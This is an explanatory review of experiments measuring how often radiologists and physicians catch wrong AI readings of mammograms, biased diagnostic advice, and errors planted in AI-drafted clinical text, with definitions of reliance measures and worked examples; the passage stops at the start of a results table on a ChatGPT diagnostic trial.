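# How often clinicians catch wrong AI diagnoses and errors in AI-drafted messages and notes

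## What clinicians are asked to check, and how a missed error is measured

Clinicians use two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on scans, mammograms or tissue slides, or scores the likelihood of disease. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to write text on request, suggest diagnoses for described cases and draft clinical notes and replies to patients. Both make mistakes, so hospitals and clinics usually have a clinician check the output before it affects a patient. A growing number of experiments test how often clinicians notice the errors.

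Clinicians check AI output quite differently when interpreting a case than when editing a draft. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI marks on the screen can form her own view of the image, compare it with the suggestion and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A physician who opens an AI-drafted reply to a patient sees a finished text, and has to look elsewhere for evidence that it is wrong, such as in the medication list, last week's blood results or the patient's earlier messages. With an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign), the consultation is already over, and the clinician's memory may be the main thing to check the note against. Drafts also look complete, so a clinician can send one without checking it.

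### Reader studies and the true diagnosis

Most of the evidence on interpretation comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnosis the researchers already know. The researchers establish that diagnosis with a more reliable method than the reading being tested, typically a biopsy or, for a healthy patient, enough follow-up for a missed cancer to have become apparent. In one small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each reviewed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. Some annotations marked real aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst, while others marked harmless variants of normal anatomy, such as an artery that divides and rejoins.

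Two figures describe how well a reader or an AI system does on such a set:

Sensitivity = diseased cases called diseased ÷ all diseased cases

Specificity = healthy cases called healthy ÷ all healthy cases

A false negative, where the AI marks nothing or gives a low score although disease is present, lowers the AI's sensitivity. A false positive, where the AI marks disease that is not there, lowers its specificity.

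Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common a disease is, but the share of positive results that are correct does. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* included 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, a share far higher than in routine screening. The commercial AI product had a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%. When the researchers reweighted the results to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, having the AI read first and a radiologist second led to the recall of 20.8% of women, and only 2.7% of those recalled had cancer. Researchers include a high proportion of cancers in their case sets because readers would otherwise have to review thousands of mammograms to see enough cancers, and even more to see enough that the AI had missed.

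Mammography studies often record a grade instead of a yes or no. Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram is on a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). It runs from 1 (nothing to report) through 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign) and 4 (suspicious) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an incomplete examination and 6 for cancer already proved by biopsy. A difference of one grade can change a patient's care, since a 3 usually leads to another examination some months later and a 4 to a biopsy. But after either a 1 or a 2, the woman returns to routine screening, so a study that counts every departure from the correct grade as an error will include some errors that would have changed nothing for the patient.

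### Automation bias, anchoring and ordinary error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, so that the system's error becomes the user's. The term comes from aviation research, and much of the clinical literature takes it from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). Automation bias includes errors of commission, such as ordering a biopsy because the AI marked healthy tissue, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the AI marked nothing.

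Anchoring is a broader habit. People who see a number before giving their own estimate drift towards that number, wherever it came from. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it separately from automation bias, which few clinical studies do. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For anchoring the basic measure is the weight of advice:

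Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the AI's number had no effect, and a value of 1 means the pathologist adopted it outright. The average was 0.51 in a variant of this formula whose values always fall between 0 and 1. The AI's number had less influence when it was poor, but it still had some.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing, as the line between right and wrong decisions. The same weight of advice can occur with or without automation bias. In a hypothetical case, a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is 0.5, but both of the pathologist's answers are above 25%, so the laboratory does the same thing either way. If the pathologist instead starts at a correct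 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the final answer is 30%, the weight is again 0.5, but a right decision has become a wrong one.

It is unclear how much of this is specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers report as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, a distinction that matters to anyone hoping to fix the problem by changing the software.

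A wrong final answer can also have nothing to do with advice, since clinicians make mistakes unaided and the cases an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. Researchers disagree on how to classify a case where the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was wrong, and the clinician stayed wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several schemes. Such a case is over-reliance under the traditional scheme but is excluded under the one on which RSR and RAIR (defined below) are based. Excluding it seems better for measuring automation bias, because the case doesn't show whether the AI changed anything.

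### Where the errors come from

Experimenters need wrong outputs to show to clinicians, and they get them in three main ways.

In some studies, the experimenters simulate the AI by writing the suggestions themselves and presenting them as the output of an AI system. In the mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS grade. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Simulation lets the experimenters choose which cases carry an error and of what kind. They can also show the same case with correct advice to one reader and wrong advice to another, so that differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison. However, invented errors may be cruder or subtler than those of any actual product, and 12 in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use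 would make.

The alternative is to run a real AI system and select cases so that they include many of its errors. Rosbach and colleagues did roughly this. They trained their cell-detection model on one set of breast-cancer images and then applied it to tissue from three sets, where it was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. These errors resemble the ones clinicians will meet, including any visible signs that might reveal them. But the experimenters can't choose which cases the AI gets wrong. Since the AI tends to fail on difficult cases, clinicians' poor performance on those cases could come from the AI's influence or from the difficulty. An accurate system also produces very few errors to study unless the experimenters select heavily for them.

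To study replies and notes, experimenters usually plant a mistake in a draft, such as a wrong dose or an out-of-date test result, and check whether it remains in the clinician's final version. There is no diagnosis to get right, so the list of planted errors serves as the answer key. This method measures how often clinicians catch those particular mistakes, but finding out how often real drafts contain them requires a separate count of errors in a working system's output.

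All three designs also need an unaided reading to measure how much the AI contributed to a miss. One way to get it, used in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), is to have each person answer, see the advice, then answer again. This ties every change of mind to a particular case, but some people would have revised on a second look anyway, and having committed to an answer may make them more stubborn than a clinician who sees the AI's suggestion from the start. Leaving weeks between the two readings avoids the commitment, but people's answers also vary from day to day. A separate control group avoids both problems, but researchers can then compare only averages, not individual changes of mind. With drafts, the comparison is even less exact. A physician who writes a reply from scratch will rarely make the same mistake that was planted in the draft but may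 well make others, so the fair comparison is between all the errors in both sets of finished replies.

### The measures

The simplest approach splits accuracy by whether the AI was right:

Accuracy under right advice = final answers that are right where the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right

Accuracy under wrong advice = final answers that are right where the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

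A harmful switch is a change from a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. Schemmer and colleagues turn such changes into a pair of rates, relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR):

RSR = cases where the clinician kept a right first answer against wrong AI advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI wrong

RAIR = cases where the clinician gave up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI right

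RSR and RAIR both run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, and 1 − RSR is the rate of harmful switches among the cases where one was possible. The two have to be read together, because a person who ignores the AI completely scores a perfect RSR. Schemmer and colleagues had crowd workers sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and those who got advice without explanations had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. The low RAIR suggests that their high RSR came from seldom changing their minds rather than from careful checking, and their accuracy was no better after the advice (54%) than before it (56%).

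For drafts the corresponding figure is the miss rate:

Miss rate = wrong AI outputs that the clinician accepts or leaves uncorrected ÷ all wrong AI outputs shown

When researchers plant errors in drafts, the miss rate depends on whether they count errors or drafts. If a draft contains two errors and the physician corrects one, the miss rate per error is 50%, but the patient still receives a message that contains a mistake.

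Studies differ in which of these measures they report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice in general, lists 13 studies that measure over-reliance, 10 that use RAIR and 9 that use RSR. Studies also differ in the denominator they use, which can strongly affect the impression a result gives. Rosbach and colleagues found 38 harmful switches among 560 AI-assisted estimates and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. But a harmful switch can only happen when the AI is wrong and the pathologist was initially right, so the rate among those cases must be higher. Some of the 38 switches may not have been caused by the AI, because estimates by eye vary and there was no second unaided round to show how many would have crossed the 25% line anyway. The same gap appears in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*,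 a dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026). Only 23 of 736 decisions, about 3%, went from right to wrong, but when physicians who had been right received wrong advice, they kept their right answer in only 31 of 48 cases.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a clinician reads 100 cases alone and gets 80 right. An AI system gets 90 of the same cases right. The clinician then rereads the cases with the AI's answers in view.

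| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, unaided | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinician right, with AI | 81 | 4 | 85 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% when the AI's advice is right and falls from 80% to 40% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 85%, so a hospital that looked only at this figure would miss the harm from wrong advice.

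The miss rate is 6 in 10, but the clinician got 2 of those 10 cases wrong without help, so the AI accounts for a net 4 of the misses. A study with no unaided reading would have only the bottom row of the table. Its data would be consistent with the AI causing all 6 misses, but also with the cases being hard and the AI doing no harm.

The remaining measures follow if we assume that the clinician never abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it, and never reaches the right answer on a second look when both were wrong. There are then 4 harmful switches, so RSR is 4 out of 8, or 50%. RAIR is 9 out of 18, also 50%. Those 4 switches make up 4% of all cases, 40% of the AI's errors, and 50% of the AI's errors that the clinician got right unaided. All three percentages are correct, but the share of all cases shrinks as the AI improves, even if the clinician checks no better. If the AI were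 right on 99 cases in 100, a clinician who accepted all its errors would get at most one more case in 100 wrong, which would barely change overall accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, under which reliance counts as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The invented clinician fails it because she got 85 cases right with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 90. She caught 4 of the AI's 10 errors, but her final answer was wrong in 9 cases where the AI had been right.

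## Radiologists shown wrong AI readings of mammograms

Two mammogram experiments have shaped the discussion of automation bias in radiology. A Cologne study published in 2023 showed radiologists simulated AI suggestions, some of them wrong. A Nottingham study published in July 2026 had radiologists use a commercial product on a set of cases that included many of its errors. Both groups did badly on many of the AI's errors, but on different kinds. The Cologne radiologists often accepted a grade that was too high. The Nottingham radiologists missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked, but when the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman, they were less likely to recall her than when they had no AI.

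### The Cologne experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues led 27 radiologists to believe that the simulated grades came from a new AI product. Screenshots in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, show an interface that appeared to load and evaluate each mammogram. It then displayed a heat map, which coloured the areas that had supposedly led to the grade.

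Twelve of the 50 suggested grades were wrong, and all 12 came after the first 10 cases. The researchers divided the readers into three groups by experience.

| Group | Average experience | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong | Degree of bias when the suggestion was too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
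| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly graded five or six. All three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between radiologists with three years of experience and those with fifteen.

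These figures aren't quite miss rates, because a radiologist could be wrong without accepting the AI's suggestion, for example by choosing 3 when the right grade was 2 and the suggestion was 4. The last column of the table comes closer to measuring the suggestion's influence. It shows how strongly readers followed suggestions that were higher than the right grade, with a larger number meaning a stronger effect. The inexperienced group scored significantly higher than either of the other groups.

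### No reading without the AI

In a press release, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), which publishes the journal *Radiology*, said that accuracy "dropped sharply" when the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez also writes that it fell. The radiologists read all 50 mammograms with a suggestion on the screen, so nobody knows how well they would have graded the same images alone, although both verbs suggest a before-and-after comparison.

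The gap in accuracy between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions was about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group and 37 for the very experienced. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been somewhat harder or easier than the rest, which would have widened or narrowed the gap. The gap also combines two effects, because right suggestions can raise accuracy above its unaided level and wrong ones can lower it. Without a first answer for each case, we can't count harmful switches or calculate RSR. The gap is so wide that wrong suggestions almost certainly reduced accuracy, but the experiment can't show by how much.

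In a related experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, asked 92 radiologists to grade each breast in 15 mammograms. About a third of the radiologists were from Europe and the rest were from Iran. Each had 30 simulated AI suggestions available, eight of them wrong, and had to click a button to see each one, which they did in 84% of the readings. The radiologists gave the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. When they didn't open the suggestion, they were right 61% of the time. If that is close to their unaided accuracy, right suggestions raised accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 33. But the radiologists chose when to skip the suggestion, and on average they were quicker over the readings they got right without it,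 so the cases where they skipped it may not have been typical.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include an unaided reading, and their figure for how often radiologists followed wrong advice is lower. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes the experiment. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it at least a month later. The AI grades came from a real system, but the researchers secretly moved 30% of them by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed an altered grade in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. When they graded first and then saw the AI's grade, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180, or 34%. The second figure understates how often they gave way, because the 180 readings include any in which the first answer was already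 wrong.

The Milan and Cologne results differ partly because the researchers counted errors differently. The Milan figures count only readings in which the radiologist accepted the AI's wrong grade, while the Cologne figures count any wrong grade the radiologist gave. The Milan researchers also never changed a grade by more than one step. Their estimate is uncertain because it comes from six readers in one hospital. Together, the three experiments suggest that radiologists accept between a third and three-quarters of wrong grades, depending heavily on how the researchers create and count the errors.

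### Cancers without a mark

Unlike the simulated tool in Cologne, which suggested a grade, the commercial tools in the remaining experiments mark regions of the image and score each one. The radiologist then decides on the grade or whether to recall the patient. Because these tools mark regions, they can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked.

Researchers had already seen this problem with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues reported that radiologists who read with CAD were more likely to miss a cancer if the software had missed it too. In their review of this older research, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which CAD helped radiologists find the easier cancers but made them worse at finding difficult ones, apparently because they relied on it most when they were unsure. Pesapane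 and colleagues argue that over-reliance was an underrated cause of CAD's disappointing record in practice, which people usually blame on poor software. If they are right, better software would not remove that cause.

### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a current product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, the UK's public screening service, took part. They had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked where she looked. Six weeks later she interpreted the same 60 with a tool made by Lunit, which scores regions of the image from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer and marks every region that scores 10 or more. The researchers knew the true diagnosis from pathology or three years of follow-up.

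They chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong:

| | AI result positive | AI result negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 | 20 |

On the 14 cancers with a false-negative AI result, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about 10 cancers compared with five or six. The same people read the same images both times, so case difficulty can't explain the drop in accuracy. Experienced readers could see most of these cancers, since they had found them without AI.

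Among the 14 healthy women with a false-positive AI result, specificity rose from 21% in the first round to 39% in the second, so the typical reader correctly judged three of them cancer-free at first and five or six later.

The gaze data are harder to interpret, partly because accounts of them conflict. Eye-trackers record fixations, the short pauses during which the eye takes in one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Fixations also became shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but sources disagree about whether this happened on the missed cancers or on the false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) says it was the missed cancers. The meeting abstract by Taib and colleagues says it was the false positives, and so does the journal paper, which describes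 "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks in a passage quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). The shorter fixations therefore very probably occurred on the false positives. (Hall gives the durations as 54 and 56 seconds, a slip for 0.54 and 0.56.) Correct AI output didn't change the readers' fixations.

Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less hard when the AI had not marked the cancer's location. They may be right, but the drop amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, while the typical reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. A small average drop could still hide cases where a reader never looked at the cancer. But radiologists can also look at a cancer and judge it harmless, and the figures fit at least as well with readers seeing the same suspicious area as before and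 dismissing it when the AI had not marked it.

The median reading time also rose with the number of visible marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

### Why a missing mark may do more harm than a false one

A radiologist can check a false mark by looking at the spot, finding it in the other view of the same breast, and perhaps recognising overlapping normal tissue. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, she can catch the error only by searching the whole image as carefully as if she had no AI. If she then finds something doubtful, she has to trust her own faint suspicion even though the software didn't flag it.

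*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish experiment with the same Lunit tool, supports the point about faint suspicion. It used 758 mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, shared the readings. Each mammogram had a first and a second reader, as Swedish screening requires, and both read it without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the second round, the first reader changed 66 decisions from suspicious to clear and two from clear to suspicious. The second reader changed 102 to clear and four to suspicious. Cancer was present in 25 of the 66 women newly cleared by the first reader and 32 of the 102 newly cleared by the second.

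The radiologists deferred to the wrong AI readings mainly when they had been unsure. With AI, the first reader cleared 30% of the mammograms they had graded 3 without it, and the second cleared 48%. Together they cleared one mammogram they had graded 5. They also kept their original findings more often for calcifications, which show up as bright specks, than for subtler signs such as a distortion in the pattern of the tissue.

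The other half of the explanation, that readers recognize false marks as wrong, has weaker support. The Nottingham researchers, as AuntMinnie quotes them, advise manufacturers to focus on reducing false negatives because readers may dismiss false positives. Hall credits the readers with "good specificity" on the falsely marked cases, but a specificity of 39% means the typical reader still recalled eight or nine of 14 healthy women, compared with 11 without AI. These mammograms looked suspicious to people as well as to the software, so the readers had plenty of room to improve and false marks could make them only slightly worse.

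The marks' scores may also have reassured the readers. One healthy woman's mammogram had three false marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall her when they read without AI, but only two did with it. A radiologist concerned about an area may well take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign of low suspicion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set their threshold for a positive result from the same tool at 40, because at that level it matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist. By that threshold, the AI's result for this woman would have been correctly negative. If many of the 14 false positives were like hers, the two main Nottingham results have a common cause, which is that readers let a case go when the AI's output was low or absent. This spared healthy women a recall but also led readers to miss cancers.

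This would also help to explain why false upward suggestions misled radiologists in Cologne. The AI there seemed to give a complete verdict on the mammogram, in the same categories the radiologist had to use, without a low score that might have led her to discount it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 counted as an error in Cologne, whereas the Nottingham readers' specificity depended on whether they recalled the woman. The Nottingham readers also had about as much experience as the most senior Cologne group, which was the least affected by suggestions that were too high.

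Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested errors in both directions, with four AI suggestions that were too low and four that were too high. When the suggestion was too low, the radiologists' own grade was also too low 73% of the time. When it was too high, their grade was too high 58% of the time. The asymmetry is the same as in Nottingham, but it is modest and based on very few cases. The radiologists largely ignored one of the four suggestions that were too high, and that single mammogram could account for the whole difference. Even so, the 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that false positives are harmless.

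It is also unclear how a manufacturer could act on the Nottingham advice. The simplest way to miss fewer cancers without changing the algorithm is to display marks at a lower score, but the researchers also warn against adding marks because they slow readers down. The tool in their study already displayed marks for scores of 10 or more, and 14 of the 40 cancers still had a false-negative result.

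### The fixed order and the unusual mix of cases

All the Nottingham readers worked without AI first and with it six weeks later, so any difference in their results could also reflect something else that changed in between. Some readers may have remembered cases, although the six-week gap makes that less likely. A more serious possibility is that they had become less inclined to recall women for further tests. Fewer recalls would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the false positives, and the researchers found both.

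The Karolinska experiment had the same fixed order, and overall sensitivity again fell, from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose, from 67% to 86%. The radiologists recalled 23 fewer of the 379 women with cancer and 71 fewer of the 379 without. They also took less time, averaging 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21, which could reflect reliance on the AI or just practice.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues use these results to distinguish two effects that researchers call automation bias. In one, the AI shifts the radiologist's overall threshold for recalling patients towards its own, so one kind of error becomes rarer and the other more common. In the other, the radiologist makes more errors of both kinds because she follows wrong AI output in individual cases. The first effect might be useful, for instance if it made a hospital's radiologists more consistent with one another, but the second has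 no such benefit. The Nottingham figures for the two kinds of AI error look more like the first effect than the headline about missed cancers suggests.

If the Nottingham readers had become generally reluctant to recall patients, they should also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly. Their gaze should also have changed on all the cases, but the researchers saw changes only where the AI was wrong. This is only weak evidence that the readers were responding to the AI's errors, because the changes in gaze were so small and a radiologist can become stricter about recalls without moving her eyes differently. A better design would have had half of the readers start with AI and the other half without.

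The high proportion of cancers in these test sets is a separate problem, because radiologists can notice it and recall more women. Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer, compared with well under 1% in routine screening. At Karolinska, the radiologists who originally screened the 758 women had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The study radiologists, reading the same mammograms without AI, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. They had not been told the proportion of cancers, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised it was high and began to recall more women. The same effect probably contributed to the Nottingham readers' unaided specificity of 21% on the false positives. In routine screening, readers start from a specificity of about 98%, so the AI has far fewer unnecessary recalls to remove.

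The effect on the result for missed cancers is harder to predict. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, on the general finding that people overlook more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists in routine screening, where cancers are rare, would therefore miss more of the unmarked cancers even without AI, leaving fewer that they would miss because of the AI.

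Trust, by contrast, probably makes AI errors harder to catch in practice than in the experiment. The Nottingham tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, often enough to make an attentive reader wary, and the readers had little earlier experience with AI that might have built their confidence. A radiologist who has seen an AI get hundreds of cases right in a row may be more easily misled when it fails to mark a cancer. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, points out that radiologists who are used to an AI performing well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

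### When the AI is mostly right

Another eye-tracking study, from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, had a more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists with a median of 12 years' experience read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the women had cancer. The researchers were testing the AI's overall effect and did not set out to study its errors.

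The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1. The AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed about the same, at 30 seconds.

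With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was. In RSNA's press release, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers adds that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

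The Nottingham readers may have been doing much the same. Looking mainly where the AI marks a mammogram saves effort and finds more cancers when the marks are right, but it misses cancers the AI leaves unmarked. Readers' average performance over 150 mammograms can improve even if they do much worse on the few with unmarked cancers. Gommers accepts that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers but considers the risk relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard screening.

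Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In Nottingham, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI missed. At that rate, an AI that misses one cancer in ten lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and readers must gain more than about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths to detect more cancers overall. If the AI misses 14 in 40, as in the Nottingham set, the loss is 11.2 points, and readers must gain more than about 17 points on the cancers it marks.

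## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice in written cases

A physician who receives a suggested diagnosis with a case description has to check it against the whole case, including the history, the examination and the test results, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look at the same spot again. Researchers test this with vignettes, short written cases whose diagnosis experts have agreed on in advance. Hundreds of clinicians can judge the same vignette, which makes large experiments cheap. But a vignette supplies the relevant facts, so the physician never has to decide what to ask or examine.

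### Wrong readings on electrocardiograms

Physicians received wrong diagnoses from computers long before language models existed. For decades, many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, have also printed a suggested reading. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues had residents (doctors in specialist training) interpret ECGs with and without the computer's reading. The residents agreed with wrong readings more often when they could see them, although some reached the same wrong answer without the computer.

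*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, describes another ECG study, of cases in which computers had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or to prevent clots, and the clot drugs can cause serious bleeding. If both percentages refer to the same cases, fewer than half of the accepted errors led to unnecessary drugs.

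### A model that diagnosed pneumonia by age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed nine vignettes, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

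The clinicians did two cases without AI as a baseline. Six more cases came with an AI model's ratings of how likely each of the three conditions was, and the last case came with advice from a colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the ratings came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate. In the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each rating, and the other 231 to see only the ratings.

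Baseline accuracy was about 73%. Gotkine (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, gives the changes from that level:

| AI ratings | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Unlike the Cologne mammography experiment, this one has a baseline without AI, so we can measure the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice separately. Assuming that the cases were about equally difficult, the harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit from the standard model. Without heat maps, a hospital would have been better off with no AI if its model gave biased ratings in more than about one case in five.

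The 11-point fall in accuracy, from 73% to about 62%, may also be more serious than it sounds. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, reports that the researchers calculated accuracy by dividing correct diagnoses by total assessments. If each assessment was in effect a yes-or-no question about one condition, a clinician who guessed would be right half the time. The fall would then remove about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing.

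These errors arose because the model always rated pneumonia as likely in old people. Each clinician in the experiment saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice the pattern. A clinician who used the model every day in a hospital might eventually spot it, but some might come to trust the model before they had seen enough patients.

### Heat maps that pointed at the bones

The model behind the pneumonia ratings was predicting the patient's age, and its heat maps should have exposed this bias because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of these X-rays, from a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The coloured areas lay outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

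Clinicians using the biased model were 61.7% accurate without heat maps and 63.9% accurate with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Even if the heat maps did help, they restored only about a fifth of the accuracy the clinicians had lost.

Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heat map is for and what a particular one shows. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why, and a clinician who assumes the model has found a real link between bones and pneumonia may see nothing wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, but this protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad logic. Other researchers have tested different kinds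 of explanation, but this experiment is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to reveal a biased model.

### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

A language model can give a clinician more to read than a rating on three conditions. It can list diagnoses with arguments for each, and a wrong answer may come with reasons that sound right. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested the effect of such advice on physicians in a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared first as a preprint and then in *NEJM AI*.

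All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases, and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 received recommendations without planted errors. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

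The main outcome in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Under the study's plan, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Advice without planted errors | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
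|---|---|---|---|
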